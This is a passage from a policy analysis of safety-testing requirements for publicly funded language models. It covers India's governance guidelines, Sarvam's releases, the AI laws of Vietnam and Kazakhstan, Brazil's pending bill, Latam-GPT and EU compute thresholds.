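MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, drafted them. Its members included Singh and IndiaAI's chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia, so the people who ran the funding programme helped write the national policy. The drafters concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. They preferred to govern AI applications through existing regulators, such as the central bank for finance, rather than regulate the underlying technology.

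This approach works better for a bank's chatbot than for a general-purpose model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is not yet a banking or medical product, so no sector regulator is clearly responsible for it. By the time a hospital adopts the model and a health regulator has reason to examine it, the developer can no longer withhold the weights.

The drafters recommended voluntary measures for developers, which they describe as lacking "legal enforceability or punitive action". They hoped pressure from competitors, the public and parliamentary hearings would make up for this. Companies would publish red-teaming results or impact assessments, and those that adopted safeguards might get official ratings, technical help or access to a regulatory sandbox (a controlled trial with some legal protection). The drafters also suggested that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for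 compliance with a horizon of nine to twelve months, a period that ended in November 2026. An auditor can ask the ministry whether that schedule exists.

The Guidelines' glossary defines red-teaming as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, in order to assess the security of its information systems. This is the older, cybersecurity meaning of the term. A developer could meet this definition by testing the security of its office network and publishing the results, without testing how the model responds to harmful requests. A funder that uses the term in a contract therefore needs to redefine it.

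The drafters propose a national database of AI incidents that would collect reports, in a standard format, from smaller databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report incidents confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Analysts would use patterns in the reports to classify risks specific to India. Each organisation would also have a separate system for handling complaints from the people affected.

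Reporting without penalties makes sense because developers that expect a fine have a reason not to report. But the database would mostly record harm that had already happened. The main text of the Guidelines adopts the OECD's definition, under which an incident leads directly or indirectly to a specific harm. The glossary has a broader definition that includes malfunctions "potentially causing harm". A developer that discovers before release that its model explains how to forge an identity document would have nothing to report under the OECD's definition, but probably would under the glossary's. Whoever builds the database will have to choose between them, and the glossary's is much more useful to a funder. The action plan schedules only the groundwork for the short term and the working database for the medium term.

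The drafters also advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", including mandatory approvals, "unless deemed necessary". A release gate resembles a mandatory approval, but the advice concerns rules for a whole industry, while a funder that sets a release gate is setting conditions on public money. The Guidelines do not require IndiaAI to fund models without testing them, and the drafters recommended wider access to evaluation datasets and computing so that safety testing could take place.

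### Information technology and data protection law

The Indian government argues that it can do without an AI law because existing laws are enough. The Information Technology Act of 2000 punishes offences such as identity theft and online obscenity, whatever software the offender used. Rules under the Act also require intermediaries, which are companies that carry other people's content, such as social media platforms, to take care not to host unlawful material and to handle complaints.

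A company whose model writes the content itself does not fit this scheme well. The Guidelines call for amending the Act to clarify how it classifies AI systems, and express doubt that intermediaries' immunity for third-party content would cover many systems that generate or modify content. A model developer may lose the immunity and be more exposed to lawsuits, but if it is not an intermediary, it may also escape intermediaries' duties.

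The newest rules deal mainly with deepfakes. The draft that MeitY described to the Standing Committee would require prominent labels on synthetic content and, where feasible, embedded information about its origin. The Press Information Bureau's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists amended rules for 2026 that provide for faster removal of harmful synthetic material. People can learn from a label that a machine wrote an answer about insulin, but not whether the dose is right.

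The Digital Personal Data Protection Act has stronger penalties, with fines of up to Rs 250 crore (Rs 2.5 billion) for failures such as not preventing a data breach. A model may repeat personal information from its training data, so developers have good reason to test for such leaks. But the drafters listed several unsettled questions about the Act, including how far its exemptions cover training on public personal data. Tests for leaks would also miss other harms, since a model that passed them could still help a fraudster or misstate a pension rule.

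Liability for ordinary bad advice is just as unsettled. The agriculture ministry told the Standing Committee that many farmers hesitate to use AI partly because it is unclear who is liable for a lost crop if a system recommends the wrong dose of fertiliser. A proposed Digital India Act, which would replace the Information Technology Act, might settle such questions, but the home ministry told the committee that it was still being formulated.

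### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The minister announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on the same day as the call for proposals, and the same press release covers both. Neither the press release nor the call requires funded models to go through the institute before release.

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central body hosted by the IndiaAI Mission allocates work to universities, research institutes and companies. A call for partners closed on 9 June 2025. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, each partner was to set up a cell to carry out part of the institute's technical work, with testing and evaluation among the focus areas. The design suits India, where no single laboratory is likely to have native speakers of all the languages that need testing. But the focus areas also include AI product development, so a partner might help build the kind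 of system that another partner tests.

The Guidelines list the institute among the advisory bodies and leave enforcement to the sector regulators. Its suggested functions include drafting standards and testing methods, assessing risks, training officials and representing India abroad. The Guidelines also call for it to test AI systems, but they do not propose giving it the power to demand access to a model, see a developer's internal results or stop a release. The institute would therefore need Sarvam's consent, or a clause in IndiaAI's funding agreement, to examine Sarvam's next model before publication.

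There is little record of what the institute has tested. The Standing Committee's recommendations of March 2026 name no model that the institute had examined. Fourteen months after the institute was announced, the committee says both that it "has been launched" and that it "will be set up" with its network of partners. Some of that wording may come from older ministry replies, since the committee began taking evidence in January 2025. The committee also asked MeitY for details of its work to protect citizens, which suggests that it had not heard enough. The institute is part of the mission's Safe and Trusted AI component, which receives about 0.2 per cent of the mission's budget.

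### Research projects and testing tools

Most of the mission's visible safety work is research grants. It has selected 13 responsible AI projects, and MeitY described the first eight in January 2025. They include methods for making a trained model forget specific material (IIT Jodhpur), synthetic data to reduce bias (IIT Roorkee), fairer medical AI (NIT Raipur) and an open-source kit that lets citizens help audit algorithms (Civic Data Labs).

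Two of the eight projects could contribute directly to a testing duty. Researchers at IIIT Delhi and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre are developing a fairness certificate in three steps: assess the risk of bias, choose the measures, then test. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, is working with the same centre on Track-LLM, which looks for gaps in existing methods of testing language models for particular uses. In March 2025, members of parliament asked MeitY about five safety projects at the institute, including one on red-teaming. The minutes record that officials answered most of the questions, but do not include the answers.

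In October 2025 the mission invited proposals for tools that test how AI systems behave under stress. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* is a better specification of safety testing than anything in the call for models. It covers four areas:

1. Data and model behaviour, including mixed-language input and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.
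2. System operations, such as surges in traffic or a failed connection.
3. Safety and fairness, including harmful output, results for smaller language communities and clear reporting of the worst cases.
4. Security and privacy, including leaks of data.

Asking for the worst cases is especially sensible because a good average has often hidden a bad result in one language or subject. IndiaAI also ruled out benchmarks that nobody could reuse.

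Applicants had to address only two of the four areas, so a tool that simulated traffic surges and looked for data leaks would qualify without checking for harmful answers. Grants last one year and are capped at Rs 1 crore. IndiaAI supplies no computing, although the Guidelines describe it as necessary for safety evaluations. A small university team could probably test a model of a few billion parameters on its own machines, but testing Sarvam's larger model would be much harder.

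The timing was also poor. MeitY had included stress-testing tools in a December 2024 call, and the new call suggests that it still lacked the tools it needed. When officials told developers in December 2025 to carry out stress tests, they pointed to the new call, whose one-year projects would not finish until late 2026 at the earliest. Sarvam released its two new models in March 2026, so any stress tests it ran before release could not have used the finished tools from those projects. The call also does not require funded developers to use the tools once they exist.

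### What Sarvam published

Sarvam trained the two models, which have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, from scratch in India using computing power from the mission. Both were already in use when Sarvam announced them, the smaller in a platform for conversational agents and the larger in an AI assistant called Indus. Sarvam published the weights on Hugging Face, an American site, and on AIKosh, the Indian government's repository, so the state helped to distribute the models as well as build them.

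Sarvam AI's announcement, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, has one paragraph on safety training. The company wrote a specification of how the models should behave, drawing on the published "constitutions" of leading foreign models. It also classified risks, including some specific to India. It then collected examples of risky requests and used automated red-teaming to find prompts that caused failures. It paired these prompts with safe answers and trained the models on the pairs.

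This is a recognised method, and it is more than Chae and colleagues found for the Thai and Nordic models. But the red-teaming supplied training material, which is different from measuring how often the finished model fails. The paragraph omits the attack success rate, the over-refusal rate and which Indian languages the examples covered.

The capability results are far more detailed. The main table for the larger model compares it with three competitors on 14 tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and the use of software tools. None of these tests measures safety, and neither do those in the corresponding table for the smaller model. The smaller model's score on a mathematics competition is 80.0 in the table, but the text below it gives 88.3, which is the larger model's score. This is probably a harmless copying error, but a similar error in a safety score might do harm, so somebody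 outside the company should check the results.

Sarvam had most of what it needed for a multilingual safety test. To compare its models with others in Indian languages, it wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. It produced each translation in the language's own script and in the Latin letters that people often use in messages, which made 4,840 versions. Another company's model then judged the answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. Sarvam could have put 110 harmful requests through the same process, though it would have needed people to check the translations and a sample of the judgments.

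The order of training is another reason to test the final version. The safety examples came in the supervised stage, in which a model learns from sample answers. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for correct results, following instructions, formatting and overall quality. Sarvam does not list safety among the rewards, though "quality" may include it. Many developers add a penalty at this stage that keeps the model close to its earlier version. Sarvam left it out because it can conflict with earning the highest reward. That is a legitimate choice for a reasoning model, but it removes one protection for newly learned refusals. Evon stopped answering in the user's language during the same kind of training. Only a test of the released models can show whether anything similar happened to Sarvam's refusals, because the published attack results are for Sarvam-M, an earlier model.

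Developers also publish test results in model cards (the technical summaries that accompany a download) and in later papers. A funder should not have to search for them. It could require each developer to send it the results before release, with the exact version tested and a breakdown by language and subject.

The same applies to BharatGen, whose models include Param-1, a bilingual model with about a quarter of its data in Indian languages. BharatGen has more than four times Sarvam's support from the mission, and a public institute leads it, so the case for disclosure is, if anything, stronger. Neither the published call nor the bias instruction, as officials described it, requires either developer to publish a safety score. A ministry that wants to use Param-1 should ask BharatGen for its safety results.

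### Parliament's recommendations and the case for light rules

The Standing Committee presented its report on 30 March 2026, the same month as Sarvam's release. The committee wanted AI governance to include "stringent monitoring, transparency and accountability", and it urged the government to explore age limits for some platforms and a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. It also hoped the government would carry out the commitments from India's AI summit in February 2026, which included voluntary promises by companies to improve multilingual evaluation.

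The committee does not ask for safety tests of government-funded models in any of the 29 paragraphs. After listing the twelve developers, it asks about progress on processors. Its concerns about misuse centre on fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, in which a person uses AI to do wrong. This focus leaves out cases where a citizen asks an honest question and a government-funded model gives a harmful answer.

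The government has a serious argument for light rules. The Guidelines argue that existing laws can deal with many of the risks, and that India needs evidence of actual harm before it designs new ones. They warn that burdensome regulation would hold back a young industry. They also cite services in agriculture, health and education that already reach people in their own languages and by voice. Delay hurts people who cannot read the English version of a form. Voluntary measures can change quickly, and the Guidelines expect some to become mandatory as the industry matures.

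Officials have also denied that light rules amount to no rules. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But two months later the bureau acknowledged in an explainer that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable, so whether the claim holds depends on the sector regulators. A news report was headlined *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

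Amlan Mohanty, who sat on the drafting committee, has argued that because voluntary codes are not enforceable, India needs other ways of holding companies to account, such as transparency reports, certification and audits. He would keep the audits voluntary and wants the measures to be practical for small firms. The Standing Committee went further, raising the possibility of a binding law and noting that several other countries already had one.

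The case for light rules is much stronger when the alternative is a licensing law for every company in India than when it is a test for 20 publicly funded proposals. These developers applied for the money and already have milestones to meet, and the test would not apply to start-ups that took no subsidy. Demanding evidence of harm before requiring tests is also partly circular, since testing is one of the main ways to get that evidence before anyone is harmed. Delay is a real drawback, which is a reason to keep the test short and set a deadline for it.

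India does require prior approval for some technology in the electricity sector. The power ministry told the Standing Committee that, from 1 January 2026, suppliers must get designated computer equipment and services cleared through a national security portal before delivering them. The comparison with language models is limited, because a grid failure can do more sudden damage than a bad answer from a helpline. Still, the government was willing to impose this requirement on private suppliers whose products it had not paid to develop.

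## What other national model programmes require

In India, government-funded developers work under a funding agreement, an instruction on bias and voluntary guidelines. Vietnam and Kazakhstan now have AI laws that also cover state-funded models, and Brazil's Congress is still working on one. Neither law in force requires developers to measure how often a language model gives harmful answers before they publish its weights. Latam-GPT, a publicly funded model for Latin America, comes with a warning to users about risky applications.

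The table compares programmes on six questions. "Not found" means a search found no document. A question mark means "not researched" and is not evidence either way.

| Programme | Who pays | Built on | Open weights | Safety test required before release | Safety results published | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT, Latin America | CAF, a development bank, and CENIA, a Chilean research centre | Llama 3.1 70B | Yes, under the Llama 3.1 licence | Not found | Not found | Depends on the country of use |
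| State-funded models, Vietnam | State budget and a national fund | ? | ? | No test named; conformity assessment for high-risk uses | ? | In force since March 2026 |
| AlemLLM, Kazakhstan | ? | Reportedly a proprietary Chinese model | ? | No test named; the owner assesses risks | ? | In force since early 2026 |
| Typhoon, Thailand | SCBX, a financial group | Llama 3 8B | ? | ? | No safety measures documented | ? |
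| Publicly funded models, Brazil | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Bill before the Chamber of Deputies in October 2026 |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia), ThaiLLM (Thailand), ILMU (Malaysia), N-ATLAS (Nigeria), models in Kenya, Egypt and South Africa | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Benchmark: A.X K1, South Korea | Science ministry grants and SK Telecom's consortium | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Benchmark: SEA-LION, Singapore | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
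| Benchmark: Apertus, Switzerland | ? | Developed in-house | ? | ? | ? | ? |

### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. According to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law exempts only AI that is used solely for defence, security or cipher purposes. Ministries therefore have to comply, and so do universities, because the law expressly covers research. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no exemption for open models.

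The law also covers adapted models. It defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a model and controls the method, the training data or the parameters. A Vietnamese team that adapted Llama would itself be a developer.

Most of the duties before launch fall on the provider, which is whoever circulates an AI system or puts it into use under its own name. A ministry that opens a chatbot to the public is clearly a provider. A laboratory that only uploads model weights may not be, because the law regulates AI systems and it is debatable whether a file of weights is one. If it is not, the weights could be public before any of the law's checks begin.

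The same law commits the state to investing in large language models for Vietnamese and the ethnic minority languages and offering them as a public service, with vouchers to help start-ups use them. A national AI development fund will support research into core technology, under rules that allow for some risk of failure and simplify procedures for urgent work. None of these articles makes funding conditional on a safety test. The law leaves the fund's detailed rules to the government, which could include such a condition in them.

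In Vietnam, a provider classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk before launch. If the rating is high or medium, it writes a dossier on the system's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, then notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, explains that the portal issues an identification code automatically, so no official has to read the dossier first. The portal had not opened by early June 2026.

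High-risk systems must also undergo a conformity assessment before they go into service. An independent body must assess certain systems that the prime minister designates, while other providers may assess their own. Small firms can get help with the cost, as well as free template dossiers and self-assessment tools.

The assessment mainly covers how the provider manages the system. It checks whether the provider has measures to manage risk, controls data quality, keeps technical records, allows human oversight and can handle incidents. A language model could satisfy every item and still answer plainly harmful requests, because the law does not mention red-teaming, harmful answers or a pass mark. Technical standards could cover these later.

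### Which Vietnamese services count as high-risk

*Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued by the Prime Minister of Vietnam, lists the systems that need an assessment. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* counts 46 entries in six sectors. Transport has 31 of them, ranging from self-driving vehicles to software that assigns aircraft to gates. The other 15 concern education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking and the courts.

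None of the fifteen entries mentions language models. Many apply only when a machine acts without human approval. A bank's system is high-risk if it grants a large enough loan without a credit officer's independent approval. In ethnic affairs, a system that cuts off somebody's benefits on suspicion of fraud needs outside certification if nobody verifies the decision before it takes effect. These entries would cover a language model that made such decisions without the human check.

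A system that only gave advice usually would not be covered. Both healthcare entries on the list concern surgical robots, so a helpline that tells a pregnant woman which medicines are safe is not included. Kenya has a service in this field, UlizaLlama, which the Buenos Aires Times (2026) describes as a language model that provides health services to expectant mothers who speak Swahili. Its use of Swahili is a reason for caution, because attacks in that language easily succeeded against Qwen3 8B.

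Education is the main exception. An automated system that supplies self-study material for the school curriculum is high-risk if its source data are uncontrolled and it operates at a scale that could affect many learners. A national tutoring service built on a model trained on web text might well count as high-risk, but its provider could do the assessment itself.

The decision also repeats the law's general criterion of significant damage to life, health, rights or the public interest. An official could use this criterion to argue that an unlisted system is high-risk, but a provider classifying its own product has little reason to do so.

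A public chatbot is more likely to be medium-risk, the category for systems that may mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with a machine. Its provider mainly has to tell users that it is a machine. Officials can inspect a sample of medium-risk systems or rely on assessments by independent organisations, so an auditor could still arrange a proper safety evaluation after launch. Internal office tools, such as an assistant that drafts letters for benefits officers, may fall outside both categories, even though mistakes in those letters would reach the public.

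A separate article on public services may be more useful than the list. It applies to any agency that operates a high-risk system or one with a significant impact on human rights, social equality or the public interest. A pensions chatbot could meet the second description without being on the list. The agency must write an impact assessment that identifies risks, controls and arrangements for human oversight, and publish it except for secrets and personal data. But the agency assesses itself, and the law does not require it to include any test results.

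The rules on incidents are more demanding. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a preliminary report is due within 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up within 15 days. The law's definition includes events that only risk significant harm, which the definition in the main text of India's guidelines would exclude. Inspectors can demand system logs and training data to find the cause of an incident. If a high-risk system does damage despite proper operation, the deployer compensates the victim and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. A ministry that might have to pay this compensation has a financial reason to ask for safety test results before it adopts a model.

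It is too early to judge how well any of this works. The list took effect on 15 August 2026. Existing systems in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 to comply. Existing systems in other sectors, and systems that go into operation within six months of the list taking effect, have until 1 March 2027. A tutoring service could therefore open in December 2026 and complete its assessment afterwards.

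### Kazakhstan's law

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates from 17 November of that year and took effect 60 days after publication. It contains no general exemption for research or for the state, whose agencies may develop and deploy models themselves. Copyright exceptions for scientific and educational work do not cover model training, but developers may train on a work if its author has not forbidden this in machine-readable form.

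As in Vietnam, owners classify their own systems. The three risk levels depend on what would happen if the system were disrupted or shut down. A system is high-risk if its disruption could cause an emergency or seriously damage the economy, national security or people's lives. This definition suits power station control software, which is dangerous when it stops, but it fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot that misstates a pension rule does harm while working normally, and shutting it down would do little harm because people would telephone the pensions office instead. An owner could argue that a wrong answer is a kind of disruption, but would have nothing to gain from it.

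Some duties apply at every risk level, which is an advantage over Vietnam's approach. Every owner has to identify known and predictable risks, assess them under conditions of "foreseeable misuse", take measures against them and update this work at least once a year. The misuse requirement is the closest either country's law comes to requiring red-teaming. Attempts to jailbreak a public chatbot are certainly foreseeable, so an inspector could reasonably ask an owner for the results of its own attempts. But the law doesn't prescribe a method, an outside tester or an acceptable result, and an owner might answer with a paragraph of reasoning instead of a test.

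Another article of the law requires systems to comply with safety requirements that "exclude the possibility of unforeseen consequences or abuse". No language model could meet this standard. Each of the nine models in the Seoul study, including Meta's, failed under some attacks. Officials would have to ban every chatbot if they took the wording literally. Otherwise, they would have to decide how much failure to allow, and the law gives no figure to start from.

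The law does provide for audits. Government agencies for each industry publish lists of trusted high-risk systems, and owners must arrange an audit to have a system listed. Besides the usual checks on an information system, the auditor examines the quality and lawful use of the training data and looks for prohibited functions, such as manipulating people, exploiting vulnerable users and producing results that other laws forbid. To check properly for forbidden results, the auditor would have to test what a language model writes. But listing is voluntary and open only to high-risk systems, so a public-service model that its owner rates as medium-risk would not be eligible.

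In a lawyer's guide to the legislation, Khamidullina describes a stricter regime for high-risk systems that count as critical information infrastructure, with mandatory specialist audits, extended documentation and compliance testing. The AI law mentions audits only in connection with the trusted lists, so the wider duty presumably comes from Kazakhstan's separate rules on information systems. The compliance testing concerns information security, so it could show whether an intruder can get into a ministry's servers but not whether the model on them helps a fraudster.

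A full audit might be difficult for a model like AlemLLM, which is reportedly built on a Chinese base model. An auditor checking the training data would probably need records from a Chinese company, and the law gives Kazakhstan no obvious way to obtain them. Testing the model's answers requires only access to the finished model.

The state could impose such a test through access to its computing. A national AI platform gives developers a controlled environment to train and test models for a limited time. Its operator also controls access to state computing and may develop models itself. The government body responsible for AI approves the access rules and decides who gets priority, so it could require a safety evaluation before a model leaves the platform. *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment*, in The Astana Times, cites a Ministry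 of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development on the law's conditions. If the same ministry promotes and supervises national models, someone else should review the results.

### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil has been working on a general AI law since 2023. The original bill, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), proposed national rules for both developing and using AI, so it could apply to a laboratory before any ministry adopted its model. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) records that a Senate committee approved a rewritten text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed the bill that month.

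The Chamber of Deputies has not passed the bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that the text was still being prepared and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the autumn elections. The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

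A developer therefore has no settled text to prepare for. BrazilCham, a business chamber, says the bill divides regulated systems into excessive-risk and high-risk ones. The bill would also require everyone in the supply chain to govern their systems responsibly, with measures that "may include" human supervision, bias control and documentation of safety tests. If that wording stays in the final text, a developer could choose other measures and have no safety tests to document. The bill also encourages companies to regulate themselves through codes of good practice.

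Brazil has also not settled whether to exempt research or parts of the state. Covington's *Key Vote Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes a June 2024 draft that covered generative AI and made exceptions, including one for systems for personal use. The Senate has since passed a later text, and the Chamber is preparing its own.

A separate bill, 846 of 2026, would create a law on AI governance in the public sector. It might suit state-backed models better, because it could set out what a ministry must do before relying on one without also settling the rules for every private company. It is still only a bill, but Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has imposed strict requirements of its own for the 2026 elections, according to Startupi. A body with a narrow remit can evidently act while Congress is still negotiating, and a funder, whose remit is even narrower,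 could presumably do the same.

### Latam-GPT's warning to its users

Latam-GPT is a useful test case because no single country's law covers it. CENIA, Chile's national centre for AI, coordinates the project, and Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* reports that more than 60 institutions and 200 specialists are taking part. The Buenos Aires Times reports a cost of $550,000, mostly from CAF and CENIA's own resources. This is a very small budget for a model with 70 billion parameters, and it was enough because Meta had already paid for the original training.

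The hosting company Featherless's page for the Latam-GPT model, *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026), gives a publication date of 29 May 2026. The developers continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on Latin American data, then fine-tuned it on sample answers. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the sources of its training data.

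Latam-GPT's safety depends partly on which version of Llama the team started from. vgaraujov's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* compares it with Meta's own instruction-following version, which it describes as "built from the very same base". This suggests that Latam-GPT started from Llama's base model, without Meta's instruction training, so the Latin American team would have had to train it to refuse harmful requests in its own fine-tuning. Only a safety evaluation could show how well that training worked.

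*Local Knowledge at a Price*, by vgaraujov, tested Latam-GPT's ability and knowledge. It reports that Latam-GPT scored below Llama 3.1 on every general test but one, and well behind two newer, smaller models. The model did better on local knowledge, measured by a benchmark that CENIA itself had released, with 104,847 questions about the region's food, geography, traditions and public figures. The training therefore added local knowledge, unlike Typhoon's in the Seoul study, but weakened the model elsewhere. A ministry should not assume that Llama's safety results still apply after changes this broad.

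The project's main published safeguard is a warning in LatamGPT's model card. According to a copy on Hugging Face, nobody should use the model without additional controls in health, education, finance, justice, public safety or other areas where a wrong answer could do significant harm. The warning is honest and quite specific, and it covers much of what a government would want a public-service model for, including work in the courts and schools whose documents were used in training.

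That warning does not specify what the additional controls should be or who should check them. A health ministry in Peru could satisfy the condition by adding a filter and testing it thoroughly, but another ministry could add a line telling users to consult a doctor and consider the condition met. The card also states that the model is not optimised for languages other than Spanish, Portuguese and English. A service for Quechua or Guaraní speakers would therefore need its own tests, even though the model may produce text in those languages.

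Access Partnership, a consultancy, listed the licence, the model card, safety testing and bias analyses among the things to look for after the launch. The licence and the card have since appeared. A funder could have required all four before the launch, and CAF, as one of the two main funders, was well placed to do so.

### What richer programmes publish

South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland are the benchmarks here because they have more money and expertise than most of the programmes above. The available evidence on safety comes mainly from South Korea. Two Korean companies, Naver and LG, released the national models HyperClovaX and Exaone before the government-funded A.X K1. Chae and colleagues note that the technical reports for both earlier models addressed safety.

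A poorer programme could easily copy the practice of covering safety in the technical report. This costs little beyond the testing itself and gives an auditor something to check. It can't replace an outside test, however, because many of the Seoul team's attacks still succeeded against Exaone. Chae and colleagues also point out that a report on one version doesn't show whether the same measures carried over to the next. They want safety evaluation to continue after release, as new attacks appear. A funder would therefore need to ask for a new safety chapter with each version it pays for.

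Spain's ALIA is not one of the three benchmarks, but it is a useful comparison with Latam-GPT. The model card for BSC-LT's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606* opens with a warning that the model has undergone "safety and value alignment" but may still produce undesired outputs. This shows a ministry that the developers did some safety work, but Latam-GPT's warning is more useful to an official because it names the services that need extra controls. A good card would describe the safety work, name those services, and give measured failure rates so that a ministry could judge how strong the controls need to be.

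SEA-LION and Apertus may have more to offer. Singapore released SEA-LION as open source in 2023, so other Southeast Asian programmes can build on it directly, and neighbouring countries could reuse any safety tests its developers publish. Brookings treats Apertus, the Swiss model, as evidence that a country can develop a model in-house, so the Apertus developers should be able to explain all their safety choices. A ministry considering either model should ask its developers for safety test results by language and for the test questions, which the ministry could then run on its own model.

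### Duties from law, from contracts and from neither

In Vietnam and Kazakhstan, the law imposes these duties on private companies as well as publicly funded developers. Once Vietnam's transition period ends, a high-risk system may not go into service there without an assessment. But Vietnam's list was written mainly with automated decisions in mind, such as those about loans, benefit payments or flight paths. A language model more often does harm by giving bad advice to somebody who then acts on it. The system appears to have human oversight because a person made the final decision, even when that person could not have known the advice was wrong.

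The other weakness of these laws is timing. Vietnam requires an assessment before a system goes into service, and Kazakhstan requires risk management throughout a system's life. But a developer may publish a model's weights months before any ministry builds a service on them, and the recall that Vietnam's law requires after a serious incident would then come too late.

A funding contract can deal with both problems because it can name the model and set conditions for publishing it. No known funding agreement for any of these programmes requires a safety test, although some governments are in a position to require one. Kazakhstan's government body for AI approves the rules for state computing, and Vietnam's government writes the rules for its fund. The case for a funding condition is strongest for a regional project such as Latam-GPT, because no parliament has authority over all the countries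 that will use it. A condition in CAF's funding could have covered the release for all of them.

Where neither law nor contract requires a test, the deployer has to decide whether to run one. A Brazilian ministry that wants to use Latam-GPT while the bill is pending in the Chamber is in this position. The model card advises additional controls, and the ministry can test the model before opening a service. But it cannot make CENIA share the results of earlier tests, and any serious fault it finds will be in weights that are already public.

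A funder can include requirements from these laws in its grant agreements without waiting for its parliament to legislate. It could adopt Vietnam's rule that a system may not go into service without an assessment, and extend it to publication. It could also adopt Kazakhstan's requirement to assess foreseeable misuse every year, provided that the agreement names the attacks to test, the languages to test them in and the results the funder will accept.

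## Deciding how much testing each model needs

A funder that puts a testing clause in its grant agreements still has to decide how much testing to require. Tests thorough enough for a pensions helpline could use up the whole budget of a university team that publishes a small model for linguists. The funder therefore needs a trigger, a fact about the model that moves it to a stricter level of testing. The four main candidates are the amount of computing used in training, the model's measured capability, whether its weights are public, and whether a public service relies on it.

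### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to check, and the European Union relies on it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ (a one followed by 23 zeros) operations to train. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". Only providers of such models must also carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

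Sarvam-105B, the larger of the two models that Sarvam trained on subsidised processors, makes a good worked example. A standard estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the processors do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the six. Only active parameters count because Sarvam-105B is a mixture of experts, a design that uses a fraction of the parameters for any one token. Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, puts that fraction at roughly 10.3 billion of the 105 billion, and Sarvam AI gives 12 trillion training tokens. So:

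6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations

This is more than seven times the lower European figure and roughly one-thirteenth of the higher one.

An official could easily use the total parameter count by mistake. That gives 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is ten times the correct estimate and about three-quarters of the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The correct estimate leaves out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed the main training run, but those stages would have had to use more than twelve times as much computing as the main run to bring the total to 10²⁵.

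Under EU rules, Sarvam-105B would be an ordinary general-purpose model. Sarvam AI's technical page, *Sarvam-105B*, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, so the open-source exemption would probably remove the documentation duties too. Sarvam would still need a copyright policy and a data summary, but it would not have to test whether the model gives harmful answers.

The Commission chose compute because developers can work it out fairly easily, but admits that it is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Two other Sarvam models illustrate the problem. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) describes models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, for customers that include banks and government. If all their parameters are active, training the smaller one took about 8.4 × 10²² operations and the larger one 8.4 × 10²³. The smaller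 model is just under the lower European threshold of 10²³, although a ministry could use either for the same service. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions, so a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks competently.

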